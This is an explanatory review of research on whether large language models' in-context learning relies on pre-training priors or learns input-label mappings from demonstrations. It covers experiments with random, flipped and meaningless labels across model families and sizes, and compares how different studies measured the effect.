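# Does in-context learning in large language models rely on prior knowledge or learn from the examples?

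## What in-context learning is, and two explanations of it

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task from examples in its input, without any change to the model itself. For example, if a user puts a few film reviews labelled positive or negative in front of a new review, the model will usually label the new one correctly. One explanation is that the examples only help the model recognise a task it learned in training. A competing explanation is that the model learns from the examples which answers go with which inputs. The difference matters in practice because a model that only recognises known tasks will fail on a new one, and will keep giving its old answers when a user's examples call for different ones.

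### From pre-training to prompts

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. In pre-training, developers pass a huge amount of text through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until it predicts the next token well. Nobody sorts this text by task, but it contains many film reviews, often close to words like "positive" and "negative", and a network has to capture that connection to predict such text well.

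The established way to adapt a pre-trained model to a particular task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" along with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Instead of fine-tuning GPT-3, they put examples into its input, usually 10 to 100, which was about as many as its 2,048-token limit allowed. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still makes the same distinction, that pre-training and fine-tuning change the model's weights and in-context learning does not. Whatever the model gains from the examples therefore disappears once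 they are no longer in the input.

The whole input is the prompt. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, distinguish it from the template, a fixed text with gaps that the user fills with the material at hand. Here is a short prompt for film reviews:

```
Review: I left after twenty minutes.       Sentiment: negative
Review: A warm and very funny film.        Sentiment: positive
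Review: The plot makes no sense.           Sentiment: negative
Review: I would happily watch it again.    Sentiment: positive
Review: The cast is superb.                Sentiment:
```

The first four lines are demonstrations, which some papers call "exemplars" or "shots". Each pairs an input (the review) with a label (the sentiment). A prompt with four demonstrations is four-shot, and one with none is zero-shot. The last line contains the query, and the model has to supply its label by predicting the next token, as it would for any other text.

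Prompts in actual experiments differ from this one mainly in length. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, usually cited under its first author, Jerry Wei) includes a prompt with 32 snippets from reviews, sixteen per class, among them "trashy time" and "a pale imitation". The labels that come with such a dataset are called gold labels, but they can be disputed. In that prompt, for example, "feel a nagging sense of deja vu" is labeled positive.

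### Two routes to the same answer

The right label for "The cast is superb" is "positive", and a model can arrive at it in two ways.

The model can rely on its semantic prior, which is what it learned in pre-training to associate with words, names and labels. "Superb" and "positive" go together in ordinary English, so the model needs the demonstrations only to show that the task is to judge sentiment and that the answer is one of two words. Or it can use the input-label mapping, the rule that pairs inputs with labels in the demonstrations. In the four lines above, praise is labeled "positive" and complaint "negative", and the query is praise. Both methods give the same answer here, as they do in most prompts written for actual use, so high accuracy on such prompts doesn't show which one the model used.

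Brown and colleagues recognised this question but left it open, describing a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the pre-training text contains demonstrations just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the other end, it learns a skill from scratch. They expected the position on this spectrum to vary by task. Translation must be learned in pre-training, they thought, whereas unscrambling words (turning "alaok" into "koala") or defining nonsense words seemed more like something GPT-3 learned on the spot.

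Schulhoff and colleagues warn that the word "learning" can mislead, since the demonstrations may only specify a task the model can already perform. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by separating a strict sense of learning from a broad one. In the strict sense, a model learns only if it captures the correspondence between inputs and labels in the demonstrations. In the broad sense, it also learns if it adapts to the kind of text used as inputs, the set of available labels, or the alternating format of inputs and labels. Such adaptation can raise accuracy a good deal. Hardly anyone disputes that models learn in the broad sense, so the debate is about whether they learn in the strict sense.

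### Task recognition and task learning

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named the two explanations task recognition and task learning, the terms most later work uses. In task recognition, the model identifies a known task from how the inputs and labels look, then applies prior knowledge to it. In task learning, the model learns a new input-label mapping from the pairs in the prompt.

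They also gave a formal criterion. Let the demonstrations be k pairs of an input x and a label y, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to a label for the new input. If the model does task recognition and nothing else, then

```
p( y | x_new, (x1,y1), ..., (xk,yk) )  =  p( y | x_new, {x1,...,xk}, {y1,...,yk} )
```

The model's answer on the left side may depend on which label is paired with which input. On the right side it depends only on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels, so the two sides are equal only if the pairing makes no difference.

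If we swap "positive" and "negative" in all four demonstrations of the film prompt, the warm and funny film is labelled negative, but the reviews are the same and there are still two labels of each kind. The right-hand side of the equality is therefore unchanged, so a model that only recognises tasks must still answer "positive" for the superb cast. For a model that learns the task from the pairs, the equality fails, and the swap should reverse its answer.

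Pure task recognition requires the equality, but a model that ignored its demonstrations would satisfy it too. An experiment therefore also needs a zero-shot score to check that the demonstrations help. The formula also doesn't cover the second half of the definition, the step from a recognised task to an answer. That step relies on the prior, and theorists who treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference over tasks from pre-training have tried to formalise it.

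Later papers use "task recognition" and "task learning" in different ways. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) limits task recognition to identifying the candidate labels, which in the film prompt means working out that the answer will be "positive" or "negative". Its measure of task learning counts anything that pushes the output towards the correct candidate and away from the others. With ordinary label words, some of that push can come from the prior. The definition from Pan and colleagues counts the prior's contribution as task recognition, so it fits the dispute better.

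The boundary is still not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may learn a new mapping by relating the pattern in the demonstrations to concepts from pre-training, and that one could call this an advanced form of task recognition. Their criterion classifies models by behaviour, according to whether their answers depend on the pairing. It does not establish how the network produces that dependence.

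### Where meaning enters a prompt

To test what a model can do without its semantic prior, an experimenter has to remove the meaning from the prompt. This is difficult because several parts of the prompt carry meaning.

To remove the meaning of the label words, Lu and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection with sentiment. Pan and colleagues noticed that even the label "0" leans towards the negative class, so they randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt, which cancels any such leaning on average.

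The template can also reveal the task. In the film prompt, the word "Sentiment" appears on every line and would reveal the task even with different labels. Pan and colleagues therefore combined their abstract labels with minimal templates that have only neutral words such as "Sentence" and "Label", or no words at all. Lu and colleagues used "Input" and "Output" by default.

The input words also let a model use its prior knowledge, because "The plot makes no sense" is a complaint whatever label follows it. In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues tried to remove this source of information too, by swapping words in the inputs for other words from the same prompt.

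Names of people, places and organisations matter most in tasks about particular entities. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023) had models predict future events from lists of dated facts, for example the next winner of the Super Bowl from the winners of earlier years. They wrote each list in two versions. The lexical prompt uses real names, such as Baltimore and New England. The index prompt replaces each name and relation with an arbitrary number, leaving only the dates and the pattern of repetition. Knowledge of American football from training can help a model with the lexical prompt but is of little use with the index prompt.

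Most studies remove only one of these sources of meaning, and what a result shows depends on which one. The most common design puts meaningless labels on readable text. In an example from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a sentence about cold soup and a rude waiter is labeled "bar", and one about a gorgeous evening with old friends is labeled "foo". The model cannot have learned in pre-training that "foo" stands for a pleasant experience, but it has learned a great deal about pleasant experiences and can still use that knowledge. There are only two ways to match two labels to two classes, so once the model has sorted the sentences by tone, the demonstrations only need to show which matching applies. This is task learning by the definition above, since the pairing decides the answer, but it doesn't require the model to learn an unfamiliar concept.

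An experiment can also remove too much at once. If the experimenter scrambles every input word and the model fails, the reason may be that the task has become impossible for anyone. Lu and colleagues think their own most extreme condition would be hard for a human reader.

### What each explanation predicts

Changing the labels is the simplest way to distinguish the two explanations, because their predictions are easy to work out. Suppose three models each get 90% of queries right on a task with two equally common classes when the demonstrations carry gold labels. The first uses only its prior. The second uses only the mapping, and picks up any consistent mapping equally well. The third follows the mapping on a random half of the queries and its prior on the rest. The table gives each model's expected accuracy, in per cent.

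| Labels in the demonstrations | Pure user of priors | Pure learner of mappings | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold: the correct labels | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Random: drawn by chance from the usual labels | 90 | about 50 | about 70 |
| Flipped: the two labels exchanged throughout | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Meaningless: "foo" and "bar" | 50 | 90 | 70 |

Random labels don't affect a model that relies on prior knowledge, because the reviews and the available labels still identify the task. A model that learns from the examples has no rule to learn, because on average half the labels are right and half are wrong, so its accuracy drops to chance.

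In flipped-label tests, experimenters swap the labels in the demonstrations but mark the answers against the true labels. The learner follows the reversed rule on 90% of queries, so it scores 10%. Lu and colleagues make the same calculation for a model that starts at 80% accuracy and would fall to 20% if it flipped its predictions perfectly. A very low score is therefore a sign that the model has learned the reversed rule well, and a high score means that it has stuck to its prior.

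When the labels are meaningless, the correct answer is the symbol that the demonstrations pair with the true class. A model that relies only on priors can still classify a review as favourable, but it can't determine whether the label for that class is "foo" or "bar", so it performs at chance.

A single test can mislead, as the mixed model shows. It scores 50% under flipped labels, the same as random guessing, but it is following the demonstrations half the time and contradicting them the other half. Its scores of 70% under random labels and under meaningless labels distinguish it from a model that guesses. Real models also fall between the pure cases, but they need not mix the two behaviors in the same proportion in every test. Flipped labels put the prior and the mapping in conflict, so the score reflects which of them prevails. Meaningless labels remove the influence of the prior for label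 words, so the score reflects how well the model can use a mapping when nothing opposes it. A model could therefore do very well with meaningless labels and still follow its prior when the labels are flipped. The balance may also depend on the model's size, a point that the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) draws from comparisons of small and large models.

Both explanations can hold at once, even within one model and one prompt. Gao and Gao traced the parts of the network that match a new sentence to the labels in the demonstrations, in three models with three to four billion weights each. When they replaced invented labels with words that name the classes, the same parts accounted for the share of the model's preference that follows the demonstrations. Another share followed the meaning of the label words and arose elsewhere in the network.

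## Experiments with random labels

Replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones removes the input-label mapping and leaves almost everything else in place. Min and colleagues ran this test on a large scale in 2022 and found that scores barely fell, which suggested that models learn little from how the examples pair inputs with labels. Researchers later found much larger drops when they used larger models, longer prompts and finer measurements.

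### The original experiment

Min and colleagues tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights: GPT-2 Large, GPT-J, two models from the fairseq family, GPT-3, and MetaICL, a GPT-2 Large further trained on in-context learning. They used each model in two ways. In the direct method, the model reads the demonstrations and the query and assigns a probability to each label, as in the film prompt. In the channel method, the model reads a candidate label before the query, and the prediction is the label that makes the query's text most probable.

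```
direct:    choose the y that maximises   p( y | x1, y1, ..., xk, yk, x )
channel:   choose the y that maximises   p( x | y1, x1, ..., yk, xk, y )
```

The 26 datasets (16 for classification, 10 for multiple choice) covered sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech, question answering, sentence completion and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. The researchers drew five sets of demonstrations per dataset and averaged the results. For the two largest models, cost limited them to three sets and six datasets. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, so a model gains little by always answering with the most common label.

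"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (Min et al., 2022) compared prompts with no demonstrations, with correct (gold) labels and with random labels. Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL lost less than one point. Part of the loss from random labels arose because drawing them with equal probability misrepresents how common each class is. When the researchers drew random labels at their true frequencies, the loss for GPT-J with the channel method shrank from 5.0 points to 3.5.

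The result held with hand-written templates and with different numbers of demonstrations. Even with gold labels, scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations, whereas ordinary supervised training keeps improving with more labelled data. Min and colleagues suggested that large amounts of data mainly help teach the mapping from inputs to labels, while a few examples are enough to show what the inputs and labels look like.

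They also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but kept 97% of its gain from correct demonstrations in multiple choice. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain in classification and 100% in multiple choice. All of these scores were still better than zero-shot. In a two-class task, making every label wrong is the same as flipping the labels, so one would expect a model that attends to the pairing of inputs and labels at all to lose more than it does with random labels.

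### What else the demonstrations provide

If the gain does not come from correct pairs, it must come from something else in the demonstrations. Min and colleagues changed the other parts one by one.

"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (Min et al., 2022) also replaced the inputs with sentences of similar length from a collection of news text, with labels from the usual set. Scores dropped by 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method tested, and GPT-J with the direct method did worse in multiple choice than it had with no demonstrations. Another experiment kept the original inputs but used random English words as labels, so that a sentence about a company's revenue might carry the label "unanimity". Scores fell by 5 to 16 points for direct models but by at most 2 points for channel models, probably because channel models only read the labels and never have to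 produce one.

The layout mattered too. Prompts with only inputs or only labels did about as well as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. When inputs and labels were paired, models could keep most of the gain from demonstrations even if some or all of the content was random. MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of its gain in classification when random news sentences were paired with random labels. GPT-J with the channel method kept 87% when real inputs were paired with random words.

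These gains count as learning only in the broad sense. A user with no labelled data can get close to few-shot accuracy by attaching random labels to unlabelled texts, at least in the models and tasks of this study.

### What a small loss can show

Min and colleagues concluded that their findings suggest language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, in the strict sense of learning, but the experiment shows only that a model does not need the mapping from inputs to labels on a task it already knows. The datasets are established benchmarks for tasks like sentiment analysis, which a model can pick up in pre-training. A good score with random labels can't show that the model is unable to learn a mapping, because the prompt contains none to learn. Min and colleagues expected the result to hold only where pre-training had already captured some of the link between inputs and labels.

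A model that uses every pair in the prompt could also lose little accuracy when the labels are random. Suppose a learner considers only two rules for film reviews, the normal one and its reverse, and starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the normal one. Suppose it also treats labels as only 60% reliable, so each demonstration multiplies the odds for the rule it fits by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With 16 random labels, the evidence for the two rules roughly cancels. The learner switches to the reversed rule only if 12 or more labels are wrong, which happens in about 4% of prompts. If it applies its chosen rule correctly to 90% of queries, it will score about 87% with random labels, a loss of three points. Yet after 16 consistently flipped labels, the same learner would favour the reversed rule by about 35 to 1.

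This learner is hypothetical, but it shows why a large drop in performance with random labels is more informative than a small one. A large drop is good evidence that a model uses the pairing of inputs with labels, provided that nothing else in the prompt has changed. A small drop is equally consistent with a model that ignores the pairing and with one whose strong prior outweighs the contradictory evidence in the prompt.

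### Differences between datasets

The finding that random labels reduce performance only slightly depends on how one averages the results. In some of the original experiments, performance had little room to fall because GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model, used with the direct method, were no better than guessing on many classification datasets. Other drops were unusually large, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences about company finances.

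Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at the datasets individually. They worked mainly with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 and 20 billion weights, and 17 classification datasets. They kept the 16 demonstrations but used the direct method and measured accuracy. By varying the share of correct labels from 0 to 100% in steps of 25, they could fit a straight line:

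```
accuracy  =  b0  +  b1 × (percentage of demonstrations with correct labels)
```

The slope b1, or sensitivity, was 0.309 across all datasets, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. At that rate, making half of the gold labels wrong would lower accuracy by around 15 points, several times the average loss that Min and colleagues reported. Sensitivity for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

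The table gives GPT-J's accuracy, in per cent, on five of the datasets. SST-2 contains snippets from film reviews, TREC contains questions to sort by the kind of answer they call for, and RTE is an entailment task. "Shuffled" means that the researchers redistributed the gold labels among the 16 inputs, which breaks the correct pairing of inputs with labels but keeps the number of each label the same.

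| Dataset | No demonstrations | Gold | Random | Shuffled | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
| TREC | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 17.9 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 44.8 | 18.3 |
| Hate speech | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 | 14.0 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 44.6 |

On SST-2, GPT-J did worse with randomly labeled demonstrations than with no demonstrations. On RTE, random labels made almost no difference, but GPT-J was close to guessing there even with correct labels. Across their datasets, Yoo and colleagues found that correct labels mattered little on tasks the model could not do, so an average that includes many such tasks makes labels look unimportant.

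The hate-speech dataset had the highest sensitivity of all, but it is poor evidence that models learn from how texts and labels are paired. Most of its texts carry the same label. Without demonstrations, GPT-J reached 89.5% accuracy with an F1 of only 47, which is what a model gets by always giving the most common label. Shuffled labels were no worse than gold ones, so the pairing made no difference. Performance fell with random and wrong labels, which fill the prompt with labels that are rare in the data. Changed label frequencies account for about half of the lost accuracy on Financial PhraseBank, but very little of it on TREC. Yoo and colleagues suspected that label frequencies had an effect and repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets with an equal number of demonstrations per class. Sensitivity was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX.

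The shuffled condition comes closest to Pan and colleagues' criterion for pure task recognition, because it keeps the same inputs and labels and changes only how they are paired. GPT-J did not meet that criterion, losing 26 points on SST-2 and 19 on TREC. The individual figures are rough because each averages only five draws. For example, GPT-NeoX scored 85% on SST-2 with random labels and 71% when exactly half were correct, although these conditions are the same on average in a two-class task.

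Sensitivity to label correctness also depends on how the model is used. Yoo and colleagues found that it was lower with the channel method, with prompts that describe the task in more detail, and with a correction for a model's general bias towards certain labels. Sensitivity rose with more demonstrations.

### Longer prompts and larger models

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment at every possible number of demonstrations. This took little compute because a language model predicts every token in a prompt from the ones before it. When it reads a prompt with 140 demonstrations, it predicts the first label after no demonstrations, the second after one, and so on, so a single pass provides the whole learning curve. The researchers ran ten models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families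 on nine datasets and averaged over 500 sets of demonstrations. They drew their random labels from the training data, so label frequencies matched the data on average.

The experiments measured log likelihood as well as accuracy. Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, while accuracy only reflects whether that label gets the highest probability. If the correct label's probability falls from 95% to 60% in a two-class task, accuracy does not change, but log likelihood drops by 0.46.

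The next table shows how much random labels reduce log likelihood and accuracy (in percentage points) at the maximum prompt length. AG News is a dataset of news articles classified into four topics.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, 7 billion weights | 0.20 / 6.8 | 0.31 / 13.2 | -0.01 / -1.4 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 0.34 / 20.2 | 0.90 / 49.4 | 0.01 / 0.4 |
| LLaMa-2, 7 billion | 0.42 / 28.4 | 0.53 / 13.4 | 0.03 / 4.0 |
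| LLaMa-2, 70 billion | 0.51 / 34.8 | 0.80 / 24.4 | 0.22 / 14.0 |

A loss of 0.51 means the typical probability of the correct label fell by a factor of about 1.7, and a loss of 0.80 means it fell by a factor of 2.2. When a model given gold labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made it significantly worse. The largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, did worse with random labels on all nine datasets, including the entailment and paraphrase tasks that smaller models could barely do.

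Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues found so little harm from random labels. The earlier study did not measure probabilities. It usually used 16 demonstrations, whereas the harm from random labels grows with the length of the prompt. Only one of its models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and some of its tasks may have been too hard for the models to begin with. However, Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations and found a consistently small gap, though only in MetaICL and GPT-J. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference either, because LLaMa-2 with 7 billion weights is about as large as GPT-J, and it lost 28 points on SST-2, where its prompts held up to 140 demonstrations.

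These experiments also showed task recognition. In the small Falcon models, log likelihood on SST-2 improved as randomly labelled demonstrations were added, but it remained well below the curve for gold labels. The drop in performance with random labels therefore rules out recognition as the only process. It doesn't establish how much a model can learn, since a model that becomes less certain when labels are inconsistent has used the pairs without acquiring a new rule. Kossen and colleagues used other tests for that, including one with flipped labels. They also think that labels may matter less in question answering, where the answer to one question provides little information about the answer to the next. This could be why Min and colleagues measured a smaller drop in multiple choice.

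Pan and colleagues studied the effect of model size more systematically, testing GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, average accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 32. With gold labels, accuracy tended to rise, so the gap between gold and random labels widened. The smallest models showed no significant gap with eight demonstrations, and the smallest GPT-3 model still beat guessing by about 10 points with random labels. Most of the models that Min and colleagues used had 13 billion parameters or fewer, a range where the gap is small.

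Pan and colleagues treat the flat line as a measure of task recognition alone, and conclude that this ability does not improve with scale. That conclusion is less certain than the widening gap. If larger models rely more on the labels, random labels should also lower their accuracy more, which could hide an improvement in task recognition. Yoo and colleagues saw sensitivity level off above 6 billion weights, but they could afford only one run with GPT-3, on six datasets.

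### Recent models and selected demonstrations

The original result still appears in newer models when the conditions resemble those of 2022. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced it using prompts with eight demonstrations and six small base models (at most 8 billion weights) from the Pythia, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The tasks were very easy, such as deciding whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat, and most of the models were 90 to 100% accurate without any demonstrations. Random labels should do the least damage on such tasks because prior knowledge is enough to solve them.

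Liu then gave all eight demonstrations the same label, the opposite of the right answer to the query. Accuracy was between 0 and 12%, compared with 51 to 86% when both labels were equally common. In the largest model, Qwen3-8B, it was 42% with seven such labels and zero with eight. A model that only recognises the task could also fail in this way, because the prompt no longer shows that a second answer exists. The drop therefore supports what Min and colleagues found about the set of available labels, but is little evidence on whether models learn which label goes with which input. It does mean that their result cannot be taken to show that labels are unimportant.

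Random labels do more harm when the demonstrations resemble the query. Most experiments pick demonstrations at random, but many applications retrieve the examples closest in meaning to each query. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, selected 16 demonstrations by similarity and then randomised their labels. Performance dropped clearly on almost all the datasets, with RTE again an exception. They had hoped that similar examples would help regardless of their labels, which would have saved the work of labelling them.

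Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, offer an explanation from experiments on classifying political texts. Adding the nearest labelled examples raised Mistral-7B's score, a form of F1 with a maximum of 1, from 0.55 to 0.77 on reports of political violence in Pakistan and from 0.40 to 0.55 on sentences from party manifestos. Choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model, recovered 74 to 93% of the improvement on the two tasks, so most of the useful information was in the neighbours' labels. When they kept the retrieved texts fixed and swapped two of the labels, such as "protest" and "rally", the model's predictions moved towards the new labels. A model that does this uses the pairing of texts and labels and so meets the definition of task learning, though it may be doing little more than copying the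 label of a similar text.

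## Experiments with labels that contradict prior knowledge

A prompt with flipped labels contains a complete rule to learn, unlike one with random labels. The rule reverses what the model learned in pre-training, so a model that adopts it must have learned it from the examples in the prompt. In most experiments, models' predictions shift at least partly towards the flipped labels, and the shift tends to be greater when models are larger or see more demonstrations. Researchers have still drawn opposite conclusions from similar results, mainly because they measured different things.

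### From correct to flipped labels

Lu and colleagues flipped the demonstration labels in stages, from none to all, on six two-class datasets that included film reviews, financial news, hate speech and pairs of questions. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, and they used 100 test items from each dataset. When half of the labels are flipped, they are effectively random. When more than half are flipped, most demonstrations follow the reversed rule, so a model that adopts it should score below 50% against the true labels.

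The largest reported drop was in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, whose average accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. The lowest accuracy among Google's PaLM models was 31%. The accuracy of small models barely changed and often stayed above 50%. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to about 50%, and instruction-tuned versions of PaLM did not fall below 50%.

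These figures are easier to compare as a share of reversed predictions. Suppose a model has accuracy a with correct labels, and flipped labels make it reverse a share f of its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Then

```
accuracy with flipped labels  =  a × (1 - f)  +  (1 - a) × f

f  =  (a - accuracy with flipped labels) / (2a - 1)
```

For text-davinci-002, f is (90.3 - 22.5) / 80.6, or about 84%. A perfect reversal would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the model reverses right and wrong answers equally often, which may not be true. Without that assumption, we can only conclude from the two accuracies that between 68% and 87% of the answers changed. For the GPT-3 models, which dropped to about 50%, the formula gives one half, but guessing would produce the same accuracy.

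Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges with size. PaLM is their best evidence, because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) were trained on the same data and differ only in size. The OpenAI models are weaker evidence, partly because the size of text-davinci-002 is not public. The researchers also counted the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights, as "small" because it behaved like the small ones, so their claim about small models is partly circular.

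Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the test with Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 demonstrations and 1,000 test prompts for each of five datasets. As the share of flipped labels grew, the accuracy of small models again stayed flat and seldom fell below chance, while the accuracy of large models dropped steeply. Both base and chat models showed this pattern.

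Shi and colleagues describe this as a weakness of large models. In two simplified mathematical settings, they proved that the best small network attends only to the most important features of the data, while the best large one also attends to minor features and so picks up more noise. This could explain why large models lose accuracy when some labels are wrong. It is a less convincing explanation when all the labels are wrong, because noise alone pulls accuracy towards 50%, and a model has to reverse its answers systematically to fall well below that.

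### Flipped answers, held with less certainty

Kossen and colleagues ran the test on models with 7 to 70 billion weights and filled the prompt with as many demonstrations as would fit. They marked answers against the flipped labels, so a high score means the model followed the demonstrations. On tasks the models could do with correct labels, accuracy generally rose above guessing, in the 7-billion models as well as the large ones. They therefore rejected the claim that small models do not change their predictions in response to flipped labels.

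They also rejected the claim that large models can override their priors, because the models' predictions remained less certain with flipped labels than with correct ones. They measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest (0.69 for two labels) when it gives every label the same probability. On film reviews, the entropy of LLaMa-2-7B was 0.52 higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. A fall from 97% to 64% in the probability of the more likely label would produce a rise of that size. For LLaMa-2-70B the rise was only 0.17, equivalent to a fall from 97% to 91%.

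The larger model was not closer to normal certainty on every dataset. On news articles in four classes, the gap grew from 0.75 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.00 in the 70-billion-parameter one. More importantly, certainty levelled off as demonstrations were added, whereas an ideal learner would become steadily surer of a rule that every demonstration confirms. Telling the models in the instructions that the labels were flipped helped at first, but stopped helping as the prompt grew longer.

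Kossen and colleagues inferred that pre-training leaves a preference that no number of demonstrations can remove. But their prompts had already reached the models' maximum length, so they could only observe that the curves had flattened by then. A model can also follow a new rule on nearly every query but with less confidence, and for many purposes the answer matters more than the confidence.

### Why the measures disagree

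The two groups set different thresholds for success. As with random labels, accuracy does not reflect changes in probability that leave the answer the same. Accuracy can also exaggerate a change. If flipped labels lower the probability of "positive" for a favourable review from 95% to 30%, the answer counts as completely reversed, although the model is only 70% sure of it. A study that measures accuracy can therefore miss a large effect in small models and overstate the effect in large ones.

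Averaging across datasets has a similar effect. A model might score 42% against the true labels on film reviews and 52% on each of five harder datasets, where it is close to guessing with any labels. Its average of about 50% would suggest that it failed to override the prior, even though it reversed most of its answers on film reviews, the only task it could do. Lu and colleagues judged models mainly by such averages, whereas Kossen and colleagues looked at individual datasets and left out those on which a model did no better than guessing even when given correct labels.

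Gao and Gao used a continuous measure, which avoids the need to choose a threshold. They measured how strongly models prefer the label that the demonstrations call for over the one that the labels' usual meaning suggests. The margin is in nats, the units of natural logarithms, and zero means no preference. In the Qwen3 base models, the margin with flipped labels rose with size, from -0.03 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.14, 0.35 and then 1.05 at 8 billion. The last figure corresponds to odds of almost 3 to 1 in favour of the demonstrations.

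Gao and Gao also split the margin into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the meaning of the words. The two parts were about equal in the smallest model, while in the largest the word-meaning part was 0.73 times the demonstration part. Since the flipped-label margin is the difference between them, these ratios imply that both parts grew several times larger and that the demonstration part grew faster. Larger models therefore have stronger priors, as Lu and colleagues suspected, but still follow flipped labels more often. The ability to follow flipped labels improves gradually over this range of models.

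### Small models and a measure that is always zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concluded that models of 1 to 12 billion weights cannot learn flipped labels at all from a few demonstrations. The study covered eight open models and eight classification tasks, with one, two, four or eight demonstrations and five random draws for each setting. Its main measure is the "semantic override rate", the share of answers that match both the true label of the query and its flipped label:

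```
override rate  =  P( answer = true label   and   answer = flipped label )
```

The rate of answers matching both the original and the flipped label was zero in every condition, which Krishna Kumar took as proof that the meanings of labels are fixed. But flipping always replaces a label with a different one, so no answer can match both. The rate would be zero for any model, whether it reversed every answer or ignored the demonstrations, so it is not evidence that the meanings are fixed.

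With eight demonstrations, 52.6% of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers agreed with the flipped labels on the film reviews of SST-2, and 51.6% did on the longer reviews of IMDB. With correct labels, the same model was right on more than 92% of the reviews in each dataset, so it must have changed its answers on a large share of them. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 for all eight models, measured against the true labels. The last column gives f, calculated from the results with eight demonstrations.

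| Model | Correct labels, 8 shots | Flipped, 1 shot | Flipped, 4 shots | Flipped, 8 shots | Estimated share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 25% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 43% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 11% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 48% |
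| LLaMA-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 35% |

Two of the models fell below 50%. By the scoring rule of Lu and colleagues, this contradicts the study's conclusion. Most of the curves were still falling steeply at eight demonstrations, whereas Lu and colleagues used 32. Model size explains little of the variation. Gemma with 4 billion parameters reversed fewer answers than Gemma with 1 billion, and Gemma with 12 billion reversed fewer than LLaMA with 3 billion.

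The prompts also made it harder for the model to follow flipped labels than in the earlier experiment by Lu and colleagues, which used only the neutral words "Input" and "Output". Each prompt began with an instruction to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG", so the flipped demonstrations contradicted the instruction as well as the model's prior knowledge.

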